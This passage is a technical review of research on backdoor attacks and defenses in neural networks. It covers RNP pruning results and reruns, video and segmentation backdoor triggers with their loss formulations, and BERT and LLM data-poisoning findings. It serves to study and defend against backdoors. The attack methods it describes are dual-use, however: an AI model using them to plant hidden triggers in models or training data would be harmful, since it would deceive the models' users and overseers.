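|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| 0.10 | 18 | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.15 | 21 | 48.0% | 93.4% |
| 0.20 | 24 | 6.6% | 92.8% |
| 0.30 | 32 | 1.7% | 92.8% |

Three filters made the difference between a backdoor that worked about half the time and one that rarely worked. The number of deletions needed also varies between runs. Here 24 were nearly enough, while 23 were far too few in the paper's example.

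Li and colleagues therefore suggest deleting filters until clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, has fallen by about 2 percent. In the posted run, accuracy had dropped only about 0.6 points at a threshold of 0.3, so this rule would have allowed more pruning after the backdoor was mostly gone. In the paper's example, it would have stopped the defender well before 178 deletions. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defenses, includes a version of the method called *defense.rnp* that has a similar setting. Its default threshold is 0.70, with a tolerance ratio of 0.95 for clean accuracy.

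The rule works only if the backdoor disappears before accuracy does. Liu and colleagues' decoy attack reversed that order for simple pruning. They also noted that a defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't determine the right cutoff. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor such as BadNets, finding settings that remove it, and using the same settings on the suspect network. They found that good settings for ANP were similar across several attacks.

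A small loss of accuracy is also hard to measure with little data. If the defender has only 500 clean images, a 2 percent loss is ten images. The defender has already used those images to fit the mask, so accuracy on them may be higher than on new images. Setting some aside for the measurement would help, but would leave fewer for unlearning and recovery.

### Naming the target class

The defender can also use the damaged network to identify the attack's target class. The network assigns almost every input to that class, so the defender can show it clean images and see which class it predicts most often. Li and colleagues report that this identified the target class 100 percent of the time for each of ten attacks. Neural Cleanse alone ranged from 0 to 95 percent, depending on the attack.

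The two methods also work together. Once unlearning identifies a suspected target class, Neural Cleanse only has to search for a trigger for that class instead of for every class, which saves a lot of time when there are many classes.

The damaged network can also be a better starting point for repair. In *Expose Before You Defend*, ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.3 percent over ten attacks. Unlearning the networks before fine-tuning them reduced the average to 6.9 percent, though clean accuracy also fell, from 92.2 to 89.7 percent.

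A defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor also needs to know how often the method wrongly flags a clean one. Li and colleagues' results for naming the target class cover only backdoored networks. The procedure will name a class for a clean network too, because some answer will always be the most common. A defender can't use low accuracy to tell the two cases apart. On ten equally common classes, a network that puts every image in the same class is right 10 percent of the time, which is also the accuracy at which unlearning stops.

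Some evidence suggests that clean networks can drift in this way. When Wu and Wang disturbed the neurons of a clean network, its wrong answers also favored one class, although much less strongly than those of the backdoored networks. Unlearning damages a network differently, so its effect might be weaker or stronger. A defender could measure the effect by unlearning several clean networks and recording the share of each network's answers that goes to its most common class. A suspect network's share would then have to exceed the range found in clean networks to count as evidence of a backdoor.

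*Expose Before You Defend* goes further and treats an exposed label as a sign that a backdoor exists. It reports a detection rate of 100 percent for unlearning combined with Neural Cleanse. The paper defines this rate as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, so the rate should involve clean networks. But the main results give no separate false-alarm rate.

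### Where the defense weakens

RNP has trouble at poisoning rates of about 1 percent and below. Li and colleagues labeled one of the low rates they tested 0.05 percent, but it refers to 250 of 50,000 images, which is 0.5 percent. RNP's performance at a true 0.05 percent, or 25 images, is therefore unknown.

The method also did less well on EfficientNet, a family of networks designed to be accurate with relatively few weights. A compact network may have fewer filters that can be removed without hurting its accuracy. Wu and Wang saw something similar with ANP. They had to delete about 5 percent of ResNet-18's neurons to remove its backdoor, but deleting more than that from the smaller MobileNet-V2 greatly reduced its clean accuracy.

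Giving RNP more clean data can make clean accuracy collapse, possibly because unlearning goes too far. In the posted run, one pass over the 500 images cut clean test accuracy from 76 to 40 percent. With 5,000 images and the same batch size, each pass would include about ten times as many updates, so a defender who checks accuracy only after each pass could unlearn far too much. Checking more often or taking smaller steps might prevent this. The problem could matter in practice because BackdoorBench uses 10 percent of the clean data by default, ten times the share in Li and colleagues' main test.

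Li and colleagues also tested RNP against two adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. After RNP, the attacks succeeded 13.22 and 18.09 percent of the time, roughly three to four times the average in the main test.

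## How later research used and tested the two papers

### How much the attacker must know

To compute the universal trigger, the 2020 attacker needs clips from every non-target class and a clean network to test them on. Li, Wang and colleagues call access to the clean training set an "impractical assumption" in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack against Video Based Action Recognition*, a 2024 paper at the AI conference AAAI.

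Their attacker is not clearly weaker than Zhao and colleagues' attacker. They say this attacker also has access to the training set and can add mislabeled videos to it. In the experiments, the attacker uses 20 percent of the training examples in each class, which is well over a thousand clips on UCF-101. Zhao and colleagues altered 30 and kept their labels correct. The AAAI attacker's advantage is not needing to know the victim's architecture.

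The AAAI trigger is also harder to see. The attacker breaks a video $v$ down into basic patterns $b_n$ that extend over space and time, with $r_n$ as the amount of each. They add a constant $\delta$ to the amounts in a chosen set $I$ and then rebuild the video:

$$B(v)=\Pi\Big(\sum_n\big(r_n+\delta\,\mathbf{1}[n\in I]\big)\,b_n\Big).$$

The function $\Pi$ turns the result back into valid pixel values. The change to each pixel is small, and the trigger exists only across the whole clip, so a defense that examines frames one at a time should miss it. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 95 percent in most tests. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that defenses made for still images can catch triggers placed separately in each frame, including those of the 2020 attack. They compared their method with five image attacks but not with the 2020 one. The evidence on the 2020 attack is mixed, since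 spectral signatures caught nearly all of its poisoned clips but Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor.

A more convincing answer to the objection came from work on still images. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who has examples of only the target class, plus some public images from the same general field. For example, someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a recognition system knows what their own class looks like, but not who else is in the data.

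Zeng and colleagues look for a pattern that points "towards the inside of the target class" rather than one that pushes other classes toward the target. They can compute it from target examples and a stand-in network. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, they altered 50 images, which is 0.05 percent of the data and a tenth of the target class. The trigger then redirected 85.81 percent of test images. At the same poisoning rate, earlier clean-label attacks redirected 1.72 percent, even with access to the full training set.

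Zeng and colleagues say that earlier methods were limited because they chose their triggers arbitrarily. This is true of Turner's attack but not of the 2020 attack, which had already optimized its trigger for the target class. They also report that neither Neural Cleanse nor fine-pruning reliably stops their attack. They argue that the trigger's features are as persistent as the real features of the target class, so removing them damages accuracy first. If so, the attack would be a hard test for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which needs the backdoor to disappear before accuracy does. RNP's main test covered twelve attacks but did not include this one.

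### Do image attacks fail on video?

The 2020 paper also gave the impression that image attacks work poorly on video. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud and colleagues say that this "disappointing conclusion" held back research on video backdoors, and they report the opposite result. They put five image triggers into video clips, changed the labels to the target class and trained I3D, the network Zhao and colleagues had used. On UCF-101, all five attacks succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, including the plain BadNets patch at 99.63 percent, and clean accuracy stayed at about 94 percent. Changing the trigger from frame to frame, such as by moving the patch, usually raised the success rate slightly.

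The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Hammoud and colleagues used wrong labels and poisoned 10 percent of the whole training set, about 950 clips, while the 2020 test that gave 1.1 percent used correct labels and 30 poisoned clips. Hammoud and colleagues note that the earlier tests covered only visible patches with correct labels. Their result therefore narrows the 2020 claim. Image attacks can work on video, but a clean-label attack with an arbitrary patch and few poisoned clips can still fail.

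Hammoud and colleagues also pointed out that video systems often test a few sampled frames and crop them, so a trigger in one frame or one corner, like the 2020 square, may never reach the network. They tried triggers that look like ordinary faults, such as lag, motion blur and compression glitches. They also found that poisoning either the picture or the sound was enough to attack a network that uses both.

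The two later teams disagree about defenses. Hammoud and colleagues found that three defenses designed for images had limited effect on their video attacks, but Li, Wang and colleagues say such defenses can catch these attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues tested more defenses, which may explain part of the difference.

Image attacks have failed more clearly on video segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels in each frame that belong to an object. With recent models such as SAM2, the user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model tracks it through the video. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, tried to make such models produce a mask (the set of marked pixels) of the attacker's choice, such as an empty one, whenever a trigger appears. Classic attacks such as BadNets succeeded less than 5 percent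 of the time.

They found that clean and triggered frames pushed the model's image encoder in nearly the same direction during training, and that the model kept attending to the real object. It never learned to treat the trigger as something separate. They therefore trained the encoder $f$ to separate the two kinds of frame:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{trig}}}\|f(x)-f(x^*)\|_2^2+\frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{clean}}}\|f(x)-f'(x)\|_2^2.$$

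Minimizing the first term moves the representation of every triggered frame toward that of one chosen image $x^*$. Minimizing the second keeps the representations of clean frames close to those produced by a clean encoder $f'$. The researchers then trained the part of the model that draws the mask to output the attacker's mask for triggered frames. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, one version of the attack succeeded 95.3 percent of the time on DAVIS, a standard video dataset. Fine-tuning, pruning and spectral signatures were largely ineffective against it.

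This resembles the 2020 case, in which an image attack failed on video until researchers redesigned it, but the attackers have very different capabilities. Zhao and colleagues' attacker only alters training clips, while Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model with custom losses and publishes the weights. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about whether someone who can only contribute clips could plant such a backdoor. They cite the 2020 attack but didn't test it, because it targets a different task.

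### Two reruns of RNP

Two teams outside the original group reran RNP on CIFAR-10 in 2024 and got widely different results. The first team was Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), who reported their rerun in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. This Jiang is Haoyu Jiang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, not Yu-Gang Jiang. The second was Lin and colleagues, whose measurements of unlearning appeared above. The table gives the ASR that remained after RNP for the six attacks included in the original test and both reruns.

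| Attack | Trigger | Original, 2023 | Li, Jiang and Yi | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.20% | 0.54% | 24.97% |
| Trojan | Patch computed from the network | 2.23% | 2.03% | 3.59% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 0.33% | 1.33% | 79.74% |
| SIG | Faint stripes, labels left correct | 0.43% | 0.89% | 98.27% |
| Dynamic | Different for each image | 15.24% | 2.34% | 1.84% |
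| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 10.98% | 4.02% | 0.96% |
| Average of the six | | 4.9% | 1.9% | 34.9% |

Li, Jiang and Yi broadly confirm the original results. They report an average of 7.60 percent for RNP across their full set of ten attacks, but the ten figures in their table average 5.8 percent. They present their own method, which averages 4.03 percent, as a clear improvement on RNP, but the corrected average cuts the gap by about half.

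In Lin and colleagues' rerun, the average ASR after RNP was 29.28 percent over eight attacks. This was better than Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), at 36.53 percent, but only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, at 34.75 percent. Against SIG, the ASR and clean accuracy were the same before and after the defense, so RNP apparently removed no neurons that affected either measure.

The setups explain some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues gave the other defenses 2,500 clean images but gave RNP only 250, compared with 500 in the original test, because it had failed to defend well with 2,500. They also used a slightly different network and the same learning rate for every method. Li, Jiang and Yi kept the 500 images and adjusted each defense's settings to get the best performance against different attacks, which a real defender can't do without knowing the attack. Lin and colleagues'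 less favorable rerun may therefore be closer to what a defender would get from one fixed configuration, although perhaps not one that suits RNP.

Lin and colleagues' results on other datasets support this reading. On Tiny ImageNet, RNP nearly eliminated BadNets, Blend and three other attacks, but clean accuracy fell from about 56 percent to between 16 and 49 percent. On traffic signs, clean accuracy stayed above 97 percent, but Blend and two other attacks still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. RNP apparently deleted too many filters on Tiny ImageNet and too few on traffic signs.

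Larger comparisons could help settle the matter. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often test new methods against few others, on few networks and datasets. Their benchmark tests 20 attacks against 32 defenses, including RNP, at five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 pairings. They include only methods they consider representative and easy to reproduce, so RNP's inclusion is a modest endorsement. The 20 attacks don't include the 2020 video attack.

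### Later uses of unlearning

Several later defenses keep RNP's first step, unlearning on clean data, but are based on a different interpretation of the result. Li and colleagues assumed that unlearning leaves backdoor neurons mostly unchanged. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) hypothesizes instead that backdoor neurons change the most. The defender unlearns, looks for neurons whose weights changed unusually much, resets them and retrains.

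Lin and colleagues use a similar rule. They select the 15 percent of neurons that changed most, then zero out the 70 percent of those neurons' weights that changed most. To check their ranking of neurons, they measured how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears, which a defender couldn't do. Their ranking matched this measure better than RNP's mask did.

Resetting the weights removed BadNets completely but cut clean accuracy to 80.94 percent. Further training raised accuracy to 90.72 percent, with an ASR of about 1.3 percent. This training penalizes large gradients because ordinary fine-tuning tends to restore some of the backdoor. Across eight attacks, the method left an average ASR of 2.18 percent, though it used ten times as much clean data as RNP was given.

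Li, Jiang and Yi also unlearn first, but they add a preference for deleting filters with large weights. They reason that a filter that serves the backdoor carries extra weights that do nothing for normal classification. For each filter $k$ they measured how much the error rises when they delete it:

$$\Delta_k=\mathcal{L}(\theta\text{ without filter }k)-\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

They computed this once for clean inputs and once for triggered inputs, where an error meant failing to give the attacker's answer. Some filters had positive values for both, so they serve both normal classification and the backdoor. This is direct evidence for the overlap that the 2023 paper warned about, and it limits how cleanly any method that deletes whole filters can remove a backdoor.

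This method also works less well at low poisoning rates. With 5 percent of the training set poisoned, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.39 percent with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With 1 percent poisoned, the ASR was 3.26 percent and clean accuracy fell by about four points. With 250 poisoned images, a rate the paper mislabels as the RNP paper did, the ASR was 10.40 percent and accuracy fell by more than six points.

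Other researchers prune without unlearning. In *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025), the defender reconstructs a trigger, adds it to clean images and deletes the neurons that respond most differently to the images with and without the trigger. This removes about 1 percent of the neurons. The method depends on reconstructing a useful trigger, which could be a problem with attacks like the 2020 one.

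The original team also used the unlearned network to detect triggered images. In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li and colleagues ran a detector called STRIP on it instead of on the original network. STRIP overlays an incoming image with other images and checks how much the network's predictions vary. A trigger tends to keep working under the overlay, so the predictions for a triggered image vary little. Switching to the unlearned network raised STRIP's average score for telling triggered images from clean ones from 0.54, near chance, to 0.91. This could help a defender who must keep using a suspect network and wants to screen its inputs.

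### From image networks to language models

Li and colleagues also tested the extended defense on text. They used BERT, a fairly small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. The triggers were rare words, inserted sentences or particular grammatical structures. The results were much weaker than on images, where the average ASR after the defense was 1.37 percent:

| Text dataset | Classes | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after unlearning and pruning | Clean accuracy after unlearning and pruning |
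|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 43.12% | 24.09% | 88.67% |
| IMDB | 2 | 23.12% | 21.93% | 90.94% |
| Twitter | 2 | 33.75% | 16.98% | 93.51% |
| AG's News | 4 | 22.94% | 18.67% | 91.09% |

The figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success, because with only two classes, every mistake on an input from the other class counts as a success for the attacker. A clean network that is right 89 percent of the time would have an ASR of about 11 percent if its mistakes were evenly split. Even so, the defense left the ASR well above that level, and on IMDB it was hardly better than fine-tuning. An attack called LWP, which plants the backdoor in several layers of the network, still succeeded about 40 percent of the time on three of the four datasets.

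These models are classifiers, and their backdoors have a single target class. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so a defender can't unlearn until accuracy falls to chance and then check which answer is most common. RNP would need a different stopping rule and a different way to recognize the backdoor to work on a chatbot.

Jiang is also the last-named author of a later survey of large models, *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The team first posted it in February 2025, published it as a monograph that September and revised it in April 2026. It groups backdoor research by type of model: large vision models, language models, models that combine the two, image generators and agents. In the first version, about 60 percent of the papers concern attacks and 40 percent defenses. These shares reflect how much researchers worked on each, not which is more effective. The survey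 also cites one defense as an attempt to unify detection, trigger reconstruction and removal. This is probably *Expose Before You Defend*, which combines all three.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The poisoning rate an attacker needs can therefore become very low as training sets grow.

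This could be a problem for RNP, which is less effective when 1 percent or less of the training images are poisoned. But on CIFAR-10, 1 percent is 500 images, which is more than 250. The RNP experiments varied the share and the number of poisoned images together, so they can't show which makes a backdoor hard to find. Repeating them with the same number of poisoned images in training sets of different sizes would separate the two effects.

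Adding clean data may not weaken a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data. Similarly, though perhaps for different reasons, the 2020 attack worked when the target class still contained clean clips and failed when the attacker had poisoned them all.
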